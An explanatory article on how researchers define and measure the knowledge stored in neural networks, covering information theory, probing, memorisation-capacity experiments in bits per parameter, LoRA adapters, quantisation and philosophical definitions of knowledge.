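# How Much Knowledge a Deep Neural Network Stores, and How It Is Measured

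## What does it mean to say that a network stores knowledge?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which then stay fixed and contain whatever the network has learned from its training data. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can complete the sentence "The capital of Germany is" without looking anything up, so people say that it stores, or knows, the fact. Researchers have no agreed answer to how much a given network stores, because some count bits while others count facts, properties they can read off the network's internal states, or correct replies to questions.

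### From text to probabilities

A network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called a representation, and its entries are called activations. Unlike the weights, a representation changes with the input.

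An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs a probability for each label. A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its layers update this vector using the earlier text. For example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

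During training, the model predicts the next token of a text. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The training procedure repeatedly calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the average loss, then makes a small change in that direction. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

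An answer usually spans several tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the preceding tokens (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025, *Inside-Out*). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses on the tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. What a model has learned can therefore be stated in bits.

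### Bits, entropy and shared information

A bit is the information needed to settle one choice between two equally likely options. Eight equally likely options take three such choices, since log2 8 = 3. More generally an outcome of probability p costs −log2 p bits, and this cost is its code length: 1 bit at probability 1/2, 3 bits at 1/8. A technique called arithmetic coding really does compress data to almost exactly this length, given a model that supplies the probabilities, which is why Morris and colleagues can treat a model's loss on a text as the size of the compressed text. (Software mostly reports loss in natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 gives bits.)

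Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p log2 p, is the average code length over all possible outcomes. If a day is sunny with probability 1/2, cloudy with 1/4 and rainy with 1/4, the weather has an entropy of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. The suit of a card drawn from a full pack has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning the card's colour leaves two equally likely suits, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the mutual information between suit and colour is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

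Now suppose that a messenger sees only the colour and reports it wrongly one time in four. The report shares just 0.19 bits with the suit. A more accurate messenger could raise this to at most 1 bit. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, generalises this limit. It states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This holds because once Y is known, Z adds no information about X. Y and Z together therefore give exactly as much information about X as Y alone, and Z by itself cannot give more than the two together.

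The theorem applies to both the weights and the layers of a network. The network learns its weights from training data, so they cannot contain more information about a person's birthday than the training text did. Each layer, taken as a whole, computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it cannot contain more information about the input than the previous layer does.

It does not, however, measure how easy the information is to extract. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, to separate true statements from false ones using the representations inside the language model Llama-3-8B. The middle layers worked best, with layer 12 giving 94% accuracy on test statements. Layer 12 cannot hold more information about a statement than the statement's own text does, but the earlier layers had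 rearranged that information so that a linear classifier could pick it out.

### One birth date, five questions

Measuring how many bits a network has learned requires knowing how many bits of knowledge its training data contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained language models on invented biographies that begin with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They drew each birth date uniformly from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. This gives 67,200 possibilities, so each date carries log2(67,200), or about 16.0, bits (3.6 for the month, 4.8 for the day and 7.6 for the year). The facts must be drawn at random because, as they point out, a designer could write one fixed set of facts into the network's architecture and need no parameters at all.

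Suppose a trained model is given the words "Anya Briar Forger was born on" and assigns probability 0.9 to October, then 0.8 to the 2nd, then 0.7 to 1996. The product is 0.504, so encoding the date takes 0.99 bits, about 15 fewer than the 16.0 it would take with no information about Anya. A model that had learned only the month would save 3.6 bits. A model that was confident of some other date, and gave the right one a probability of one in a million, would need 19.9 bits, which is worse than having no information. Allen-Zhu and Li insist on summing the loss over exactly the tokens that carry the fact, because an average over the whole sentence includes stock phrases that contain no information about Anya.

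Five investigators could take an interest in that date and each want to know something different.

The number of possible settings of a network's weights limits how much knowledge they can hold. A parameter stored in 8 bits has 256 possible settings, so it can carry at most 8 bits. Two such parameters have 65,536 joint settings, slightly too few to give each of 67,200 dates its own setting. Experiments are needed to find how close training can get to this limit.

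Testing whether the weights store the date requires a trained network. The investigator compares the 16.0 bits with the code length the network achieves for the date when nothing in the prompt reveals it.

To test whether Anya's birth date can be decoded from a representation, the investigator feeds her name to the network, records the numbers that some layer produces, and trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict birth dates from such numbers.

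A probe can succeed on information that the network's later layers ignore. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can replace the part of the representation that the probe reads with the corresponding part for a person born on a different day, then check whether the network's output changes to that person's birthday.

*Will the model state it when asked?* The investigator types "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" and checks the reply.

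An earlier experiment on the same kind of biographies shows that a yes to the second question does not guarantee a yes to the fifth. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a network on one biography for each of 100,000 people, with the six sentences always in the same order. The network learned the text almost perfectly, getting the first token of each attribute right more than 99% of the time. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half. It got 9.7% right on average over the six attributes. It got 33% of birth dates right, and the birth date was the only attribute that always came straight after the name.

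A probe that predicted the employer from the representation just after the name was right about 2% of the time. Its accuracy stayed near that level until the token directly before the employer, where it rose to almost 100%. The network had learned to produce the employer from the name together with all the sentences in between, so it answered poorly when a question supplied only the name. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%, and probes could predict all six attributes right after the name. Both runs used the same facts about each person, so the number of bits to learn was also the same.

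Large commercial models show a similar gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet without first writing out intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering questions. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since encoding required success on either of two tasks, while recall required success on all four questions, two of which gave the object of the fact and asked for its subject. The definitions probably do not account for all of it, given how Allen-Zhu and Li's network behaved.

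### Particulars and general structure

A language model asked to add two numbers can give the right sum even if that sum never occurred in its training text. Morris and colleagues use this case to argue that producing a string doesn't prove the model memorised it. The saving in bits looks the same whether the model memorised the sum or calculated it, but the weights contain very different things in the two cases. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table that uses 11 bits for each sum takes 8.9 million bits. The schoolbook procedure for adding and carrying fits into a few lines of program and also works for pairs that nobody wrote down. Random birth dates have no such procedure, so storing them for a million people takes 16 million bits, and learning the first 999,999 doesn't help predict the last.

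The invented biographies also contain a small piece of general structure. Each person works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. Allen-Zhu and Li count 47.6 bits for each person, excluding the name. The working city adds nothing to this count, because a network that has learned where 263 employers are based can fill in the city for any number of people.

Real text mixes the two kinds, often within one fact. Suppose a biography describes a footballer who is still playing. A model whose training data never included the name can still narrow 200 possible birth years to perhaps 20, which removes 3.3 bits of uncertainty without any memory of the person. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish what they call unintended memorisation, the information a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what the general pattern of the data would supply.

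### What philosophers would ask for

None of this settles whether "knowledge" is the right word. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from epistemology to language models. All but Williamson's build on belief, which the paper defines as high confidence in a statement relative to the alternatives. The last column of the table compares each definition with what a count of bits could show.

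| Philosopher | A model knows a statement if | What a bit count could show |
|---|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | it is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | truth and belief, but not the consequences |
| Robert Nozick | it is true, and the model believes it with some justification | truth and belief |
| Timothy Williamson | it belongs to the model's stock of knowledge, knowledge being too basic to break down into parts | membership, if the weights as a whole are the stock |
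| Linda Zagzebski | it is true, and the model believes it purely out of aiming at the truth | truth and belief |
| J. L. Austin | the model probably has true beliefs both about it and about relevant statements that follow from it | truth and belief, and the consequences if someone measures those as well |

A model can save many of the bits needed to encode a fact without believing it. A model that gives Anya's true birth date a probability of 0.01 has saved 9.4 of the 16.0 bits, but it may also give a wrong date a probability of 0.9, and that date then counts as its belief. The true date is guaranteed to rank first only if its remaining code length is below 1 bit, which means it has more than half of the probability. A total summed over a million people doesn't show which people's dates meet this threshold.

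Checking what follows from a fact is a harder test, as Fierro and colleagues found with a small example. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. On Sartwell's definition, it therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. On Austin's it does, because the belief about eggs is right for nearly all mammals, and on Nozick's it does too, because it could give a sound step-by-step explanation when asked. A similar test for Anya would measure the code length of further statements, such as that she turned 18 in 2014.

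No count can show whether a model's belief is justified or aims at truth. The date October 2 takes the same number of bits to store whether the model learned it from a reliable register or from a careless page that happened to be right. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing a belief back to the training text that produced it, which is a separate task from counting.

Williamson's definition is therefore the only one that a bit count could meet on its own, and then only on the loosest reading of "stock of knowledge". It was also the least popular definition in a survey by Fierro and colleagues of 105 volunteers, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. In the survey, 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists disagreed with it, while majorities of both groups accepted Zagzebski's. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no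 and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists.

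## How many bits can a network be made to memorise?

A network can hold at most the number of its parameters times the bits in each, so a million 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 million bits. This limit applies however the network is trained, but the actual capacity is much lower. Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, because swapping two units in a hidden layer along with their weights changes nothing. Training also moves the weights in small steps and reaches only some of the remaining settings.

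Researchers test how close networks can get to the ceiling by training them to memorise random labels or random text. Like the random birth dates, these data follow no rule and contain a known number of bits.

### Two random labels per weight

Mathematicians solved this problem exactly for the simplest network, a single threshold unit, long before anyone trained a large one. The unit multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin of d-dimensional space, separating the input points that produce a 1 from those that produce a 0.

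Thomas Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, counted how many labellings of N points such a boundary can produce. The points can be anywhere, provided that no d of them lie on one flat surface through the origin. The count is

C(N,d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1.

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Each labelling of N points that the unit can produce can be extended to a new point with at least one label. Both labels are possible if some boundary that produces the labelling can pass exactly through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N,d−1) labellings can be extended with both labels, and C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d−1).

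A unit with three weights can produce 22 of the 32 labellings of five points. A sixth point adds C(5,2) = 10, which makes 32 of 64 and matches the formula: 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32. Three weights therefore have an even chance of fitting six random labels. For any d, the unit can produce exactly half of the labellings when N = 2d, and if d is large, the fraction falls sharply around that point. With 100 weights, the unit can produce about 93% of the labellings of 180 points but only 9% of the labellings of 220. Each random label carries one bit, so the capacity is two bits per weight. Cover's weights are real numbers with unlimited precision, so the limit comes from the geometry of the boundary.

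Elizabeth Gardner (1988), in *The space of interactions in neural network models*, arrived at the same figure using methods from statistical physics. She calculated what share of all weight settings fits a given number of random labels, and found the number at which this share shrinks to nothing. Her method can also demand a margin κ, meaning that the sum has to clear the threshold by κ standard deviations. The number of labels per weight is then

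α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, integrated from −κ to infinity,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. Without a margin the integral is 1/2, which gives two labels per weight. With a margin of one standard deviation it is 1.92, which gives 0.52. A unit whose answers have to survive that much disturbance can store only about a quarter as much.

### A thousand bits in one weight

Networks with several layers can in principle store far more labels per weight. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that about √N parameters are enough to memorise any labelling of N points that are not too close together. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a thousand parameters could store a million labels.

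The proof depends on very precise weights. It sorts the points into about √N groups, stores each group's labels in the binary digits of a single weight, and uses further layers to read out the digit for a given point. A million random labels contain a million bits, so the thousand weights must average at least a thousand bits each. Rounding such a weight to 16 bits would erase nearly all of its labels. With 32-bit weights, storing a million random labels takes at least 31,250 weights.

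Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, report that Kajitsuka and Sato proved a square-root result for transformers as well. Transformers are the design behind current language models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training may never find them.

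### Random labels on photographs

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) took the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which are sorted into ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. With ordinary training, an image classifier with 1.65 million parameters still learned all 50,000 random labels, although it could only guess on new photographs.

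A label chosen from ten equally likely options carries 3.32 bits, so the network had stored 166,000 bits, or 0.10 bits per parameter. In the same experiment on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network got 95.2% of the labels right. That comes to about 12 million bits in roughly 24 million parameters, or half a bit per parameter.

The result was a surprise because a common explanation for networks doing well on new data was that they lacked the capacity to memorise their training data. Zhang and colleagues did not need to find the capacity itself and did not keep adding photographs until a network failed, so both figures are only lower bounds.

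### Random text and the figure of 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on increasingly large sets of random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. To measure how much of a sequence a model had memorised, they subtracted the code length that the trained model assigned to it from 704 bits. If the code length is 104 bits, for example, the model has memorised 600 bits of the sequence.

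Even a perfect memoriser can't save all 704 bits. It has to divide its probability among all the sequences in the dataset, so if there are a million, encoding each one still takes about 20 bits on average, the number needed to pick out one sequence from a million.

Morris and colleagues then added up the savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets. Suppose a model can hold 7 million bits. It can memorise nearly all of 5,000 sequences, which contain 3.5 million bits, but given 20,000 sequences, which contain 14 million bits, it still saves only about 7 million. The total savings levelled off in this way in their models, and they took the largest total across all dataset sizes as the capacity.

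Capacity was close to proportional to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 for models trained in the 32-bit format fp32. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, and the models used 22% of the 16-bit ceiling and 12% of the 32-bit ceiling. The shape of the model made a bigger difference. Among single-layer models trained in bfloat16, capacity fell from about 3.9 bits per parameter in the narrowest to about 2.9 in the widest. These figures are again lower bounds, since training may have missed weights that memorise more.

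One figure caption in the paper misleadingly gives the capacity of a model with 6.86 million parameters as 23.9 MB. In megabytes, that would be 191 million bits, or almost 28 per parameter, which is impossible with 16-bit parameters. The results table lists 25.1 million bits, or 3.7 per parameter, so "MB" must stand for millions of bits. The text also gives a range of 3.56 to 3.65 million bits for the model's memorisation, which doesn't fit the table either, since it would be only half a bit per parameter.

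Random tokens are an artificial thing to store. For facts, Allen-Zhu and Li put the capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

### What happens with real text

To separate unintended memorisation from general knowledge in real text, Morris and colleagues compare the model they are studying with a reference model, a larger one trained on the full range of the data, which represents the general pattern. If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the studied model, the 50-bit difference is unintended memorisation. If it takes 220 bits with the studied model, they count zero. The rest of what the studied model has learned about the sentence is generalisation.

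The accuracy of this split depends on the reference model. If the reference model was trained on little chess notation, the other model's general knowledge of chess will be counted as memorisation of particular games. If the reference model has memorised the sentence, the other model's memorisation of it won't be counted. Random tokens don't have this problem because the experimenter knows the true distribution. The results for real text are therefore less certain than the figure of 3.6 bits.

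Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages from the web, with duplicates removed. As the dataset grew, unintended memorisation first rose, as it had with random tokens. It fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity, and the model began to generalise. The original paper called this change "grokking", a word that usually describes networks that fit their training data long before they do well on new data. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word from its summary but keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits.

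Morris and colleagues also suggest an explanation for double descent, in which a network's performance on new data gets worse before it improves again as the dataset or the network grows. Earlier work compared the number of examples with the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues instead compared the dataset's size with the model's capacity, both in bits, using the reference model to find the dataset's compressed size. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can't store every example separately has to use what the examples have in common. The curves fit this explanation, but nobody looked inside the models to confirm it.

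Capacity also matters for privacy, because it affects how well membership inference attacks work. These attacks try to tell whether a text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Morris and colleagues found that the attack's success followed an S-shaped curve as the ratio of capacity to dataset size changed. They fitted the curve to small models and tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Its predictions were good at both ends of the curve and worst in the steep middle.

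For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the curve predicts that the attack does no better than guessing. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, or about an eighth of a bit for a 64-token passage. Ordinary differences between texts would hide such a small effect.

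However, models don't spread their capacity evenly, and text that appears many times can take up far more than its share. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) cites earlier work in which commercial language models reproduced much of the first Harry Potter book when prompted with only its opening tokens.

### Why other experiments give other figures

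Experiments from 2026 put the capacity between half a bit and almost four bits per parameter. The closest match to Morris and colleagues is *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026), which uses the same kind of random sequences. Tan, Du and Feng mainly studied adapters, but when they trained all the weights of a small language model, they measured 3.95 bits per parameter.

A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished network while the network's own weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the network uses W + (a/r)BA instead of W, where a is a fixed scale and the rank r is the number of columns in B. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, while its rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072. People often publish adapters separately, and an adapter's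 capacity limits how much private training data it could reveal. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

Four other experiments tested memorisation with different data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye trained transformers with fewer than 21,000 parameters to attach random labels to random inputs. In *Memory 2*, a blog post from March 2026, Liu did the same with simpler networks that have no attention. Nguyen and colleagues used random strings of 100 binary digits. Basareh and colleagues used random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object.

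| Experiment | Material to memorise | Weights trained | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | random tokens | a whole transformer | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | a whole transformer | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | random tokens | a LoRA adapter | 2.0–3.4 |
| Liu | random labels | a two-layer network without attention | 2.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | a one-layer transformer | 2.04–2.19 (larger datasets) |
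| Liu | random labels | a linear model | 1 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | a two-layer transformer | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary strings | transformers with 1 or 12 layers | about 0.5 or 1 |

**Training time.** When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of their small model, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The figure was still rising by 2–4% with each doubling of the number of steps. The last part of a network's capacity takes especially long to fill. According to a curve that Song and Ye fitted to their results, a network needs about 37 passes through a dataset that takes up a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 if the dataset takes up half.

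Unequal repetition has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues presented each string to the network with a frequency proportional to 1/k, where k is the string's rank, to imitate the uneven frequencies of natural data. Over a full training run of their 12-layer models, the most common of the 100,000 strings appeared about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. Most of the training therefore repeated strings the network had probably already learned.

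Networks also memorise new strings faster after training on earlier ones. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings partway through training, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered faster than it had first risen. Their largest one-layer model learned some of the new strings after training on them once.

**Optimiser settings.** Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and with dropout, which randomly switches off some activations. Both make memorisation harder. They chose these settings to study grokking rather than to store as much as possible, and they present their 0.785 bits as what their networks achieved, not as a limit. They didn't repeat the capacity measurement without these settings, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to them.

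Basareh and colleagues did test the effect of tuning, by looking for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of facts without error. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the token table (which holds one vector for each token) had to grow roughly as N^1.5 for N facts. When they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of N. With the fuller tuning, a set of 49,920 facts required 4,617 parameters outside the table.

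**Which parameters count.** From this result, Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows much faster than the number of parameters, contrary to earlier experiments. But the facts in their largest dataset contain 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each of those 4,617 parameters, which is more than a 32-bit parameter can hold. Most of the information must be in the token table, which that count leaves out. The table gains a row with every new subject and here makes up 99% of all the parameters. Including it gives about 2.2 bits per parameter, and the figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19 for all six of their larger datasets.

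Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of subjects from 9,216 to 96, which made the table much smaller. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the network stored 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one. Their results are compatible with a capacity roughly proportional to the total number of parameters. The logarithmic law describes how wide the network has to be when the table can grow freely.

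**Architecture.** Some parts of a network store more per parameter than others. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of nearly equal size and measured 3.06 bits per parameter for one on the feed-forward parts and 2.03 for one on the attention parts. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar difference. After their one-layer networks had learned a second set of strings and forgotten the first, the researchers restored the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights. The networks again did better than chance on the first set.

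Liu found that the arrangement of layers affects capacity even in networks without attention. In two-layer networks, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. In three-layer networks with a fixed number of inputs, it grew only in proportion to the width, so doubling the width doubled the capacity but nearly quadrupled the number of parameters. Capacity also depended on the activation function, the simple non-linear function that each layer applies. Networks with more sharply bending activation functions tended to store more but were less stable to train.

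The scale of a network's output scores can limit how much it memorises. When Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a network with random frozen weights, the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the output scores were so small that the network could never give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the scores raised the figure to 3.23 bits, more than the same adapter stored on a network trained on Wikipedia text.

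Nguyen and colleagues count a 100-bit string as memorised once the network predicts 90% of its digits correctly, and they then credit the network with all 100 bits. This can overestimate how much the network stores, because it can reach 90% accuracy with as few as 53 bits of information about the string. The rule can also underestimate storage, because a string predicted with 89% accuracy adds no bits to the total.

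Finished language models pose a different problem for Tan and colleagues, because these models are trained on ordinary text and initially use too many bits to encode random sequences. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, starts out needing 1,068 bits for a random sequence that contains 704. An adapter has to remove this excess of 364 bits before any of its progress counts as memorisation. Tan and colleagues treat their figures for adapters as lower bounds, both for this reason and because the figures were still rising when training ended.

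A network may also leave most of its capacity unused, depending on what its training rewards. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in the training data of an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and compared two training methods. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in the codes. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model when an answer it generates is correct, the adapter stored none. The model rarely or never guessed a code correctly, so it received almost no rewards to learn from.

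They also trained the adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and both methods reached about the same accuracy on new sums. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter's 2.2 million parameters could have held more than 4 million bits. It held about 193 bits specific to the training sums after supervised fine-tuning, and about 57 after GRPO.

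## How many facts does a language model hold for its size?

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, compared with the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured with random text. To convert bits into a number of facts, we need to know how many bits each fact contains. Allen-Zhu and Li define a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). Because they generate the triples at random, they can calculate how many bits a set of facts contains and how many of those bits a trained model must have stored.

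### The bits in a million biographies

Writing down a set of random facts in full takes a list of the names, a record of which value belongs to which name, and a list of the possible values of each attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li's upper bound adds up the bits in these three parts:

N log2(N0/N) + NKC log2 D + KD log2(T^L/D).

Here N people have names drawn from a pool of N0, and each person has K attributes. Each attribute's value consists of C chunks, such as the month, day and year of a birth date. Each chunk is one of D possible strings, each L tokens long and written in a vocabulary of T tokens.

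In the invented biographies, the values take 47.6 bits per person: 16.0 for the birth date, 8.2 for the university, 8.0 for the employer, 7.6 for the birth city, 6.6 for the subject studied and 1 for the choice of pronoun (these don't add up exactly because of rounding). The names come from a pool of 160 million. Picking one name takes 27.3 bits, but the order of the list doesn't matter, which for a million people reduces the figure to about log2(160), or 7.3 bits each. This approximation leaves out roughly 1.4 bits per name, and including them would raise the total by less than 3%.

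The data on a million people therefore contains about 55 million bits, which would fit into about 27 million parameters at 2 bits each. The lists of possible cities and universities would add very little, so Allen-Zhu and Li leave them out. In other data, such lists can add many more bits. Listing 10,000 possible strings of 50 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 40,000, takes 7.5 million bits.

A trained model usually learns the facts imperfectly, so Allen-Zhu and Li work out from its losses how much it must have stored. Suppose, for example, that a number from 1 to 1,000 is picked at random, and training can choose any setting of the weights to record it. If only four settings exist, the model can give at most four different answers, so it will be right at most four times in a thousand. A model that is right half the time must have at least 500 possible settings, which takes 9 bits.

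Their lower bound, Theorem 3.2, extends this count to every name and value in the dataset. For the biographies, leaving out minor terms, it becomes

bits in the weights ≥ N × (log2 N0 − name loss) + N × (47.6 − value loss),

with both losses in bits per person. As with random sequences, even a perfect model has to divide its probability among all the names, so the name loss can't fall below log2 N, or 19.9 bits for a million people. Such a model therefore gets credit for 7.3 bits per name and 47.6 bits of values, and the lower bound meets the upper one. A model with 20 million parameters that stores 2 bits in each would hold 40 million of the 55 million bits. It would fall short of a perfect model by about 15 bits per person.

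### A thousand exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The datasets described 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Any model large enough to hold its whole dataset at 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly all of it. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single layer did slightly worse.

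This figure comes from observing trained transformers, while Cover's limit for a threshold unit, also two bits per weight, follows from geometry. Allen-Zhu and Li checked the figure on a second kind of data, in which people have ID strings instead of birth dates and employers. They varied the number of attributes and chunks from 1 to 50 and the number of possible strings from 10 to 10,000, and the peak was always at least two bits per weight. Basareh and colleagues' random facts gave a similar figure once the count included the token table.

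The number of bits per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. The biographies use only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and Allen-Zhu and Li leave the unused rows of the token table out of the model's size. They therefore count 88 million parameters in the smallest standard GPT-2 instead of 124 million. Including all 124 million would lower 2 bits per parameter to 1.4. The difference shrinks in larger models, where the table makes up a smaller share of the parameters.

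The wording can vary between exposures. Each attribute has 50 sentence templates, and a biography's six sentences can come in any order, so a person's 1,000 biographies are almost all different. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead repeated one fixed biography per person 1,000 times, capacity fell slightly, so storing a fact from many different sentences evidently takes no more capacity than storing it from one. They suggest that a model trained on fixed wording uses some of its capacity to store the wording itself.

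Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 experiment had already shown that models trained on fixed wording answer questions poorly, even though they store about as many bits as models trained on varied wording. Models trained on the varied biographies could use almost everything they had stored to answer questions. Only those at the limit of their capacity lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so a million biographies would need about 55 million parameters. Designs that had stored about the same amount after 1,000 exposures now differed. LLaMA and Mistral, two newer designs, stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li traced most of the gap to the newer designs' feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of activations together and are less stable to train. Removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor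 of more than 1.5 at 100 exposures but did not reduce it at 1,000. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, but they need more exposures to learn them.

### Fewer bits per weight, and weights that sit idle

People often shrink a trained model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, a process called quantisation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers and rounded the weights afterwards. With 8-bit weights, even models at full capacity still stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a quarter of what 8-bit weights could hold in theory. With 4-bit weights, capacity dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter.

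For a fixed amount of memory, 8-bit weights therefore store the most knowledge of the three. One gigabyte holds 500 million 16-bit weights, which store 1 billion bits of knowledge. It could instead hold 1 billion 8-bit weights, which store 2 billion bits, or 2 billion 4-bit weights, which store 1.4 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one rounding method, and they expect good 4-bit models to need training that takes the rounding into account.

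Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each feed-forward part consists of many alternatives, called experts. The model saves computation by sending each token to only one or a few experts, which leaves most of its weights idle at any moment. The idle weights still count towards capacity, because the experts evidently store different facts. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Capacity per parameter, counting all parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than in ordinary models after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100. Counting only the active parameters would give an implausible 17 bits per parameter.

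### Useful facts among junk

A web page can be full of details that no model will learn, such as the serial number of a random product. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took one in eight training tokens from biographies of the people they wanted the model to learn about, and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training, but the model stored about one-twentieth as many bits of this information as it did without the extra biographies.

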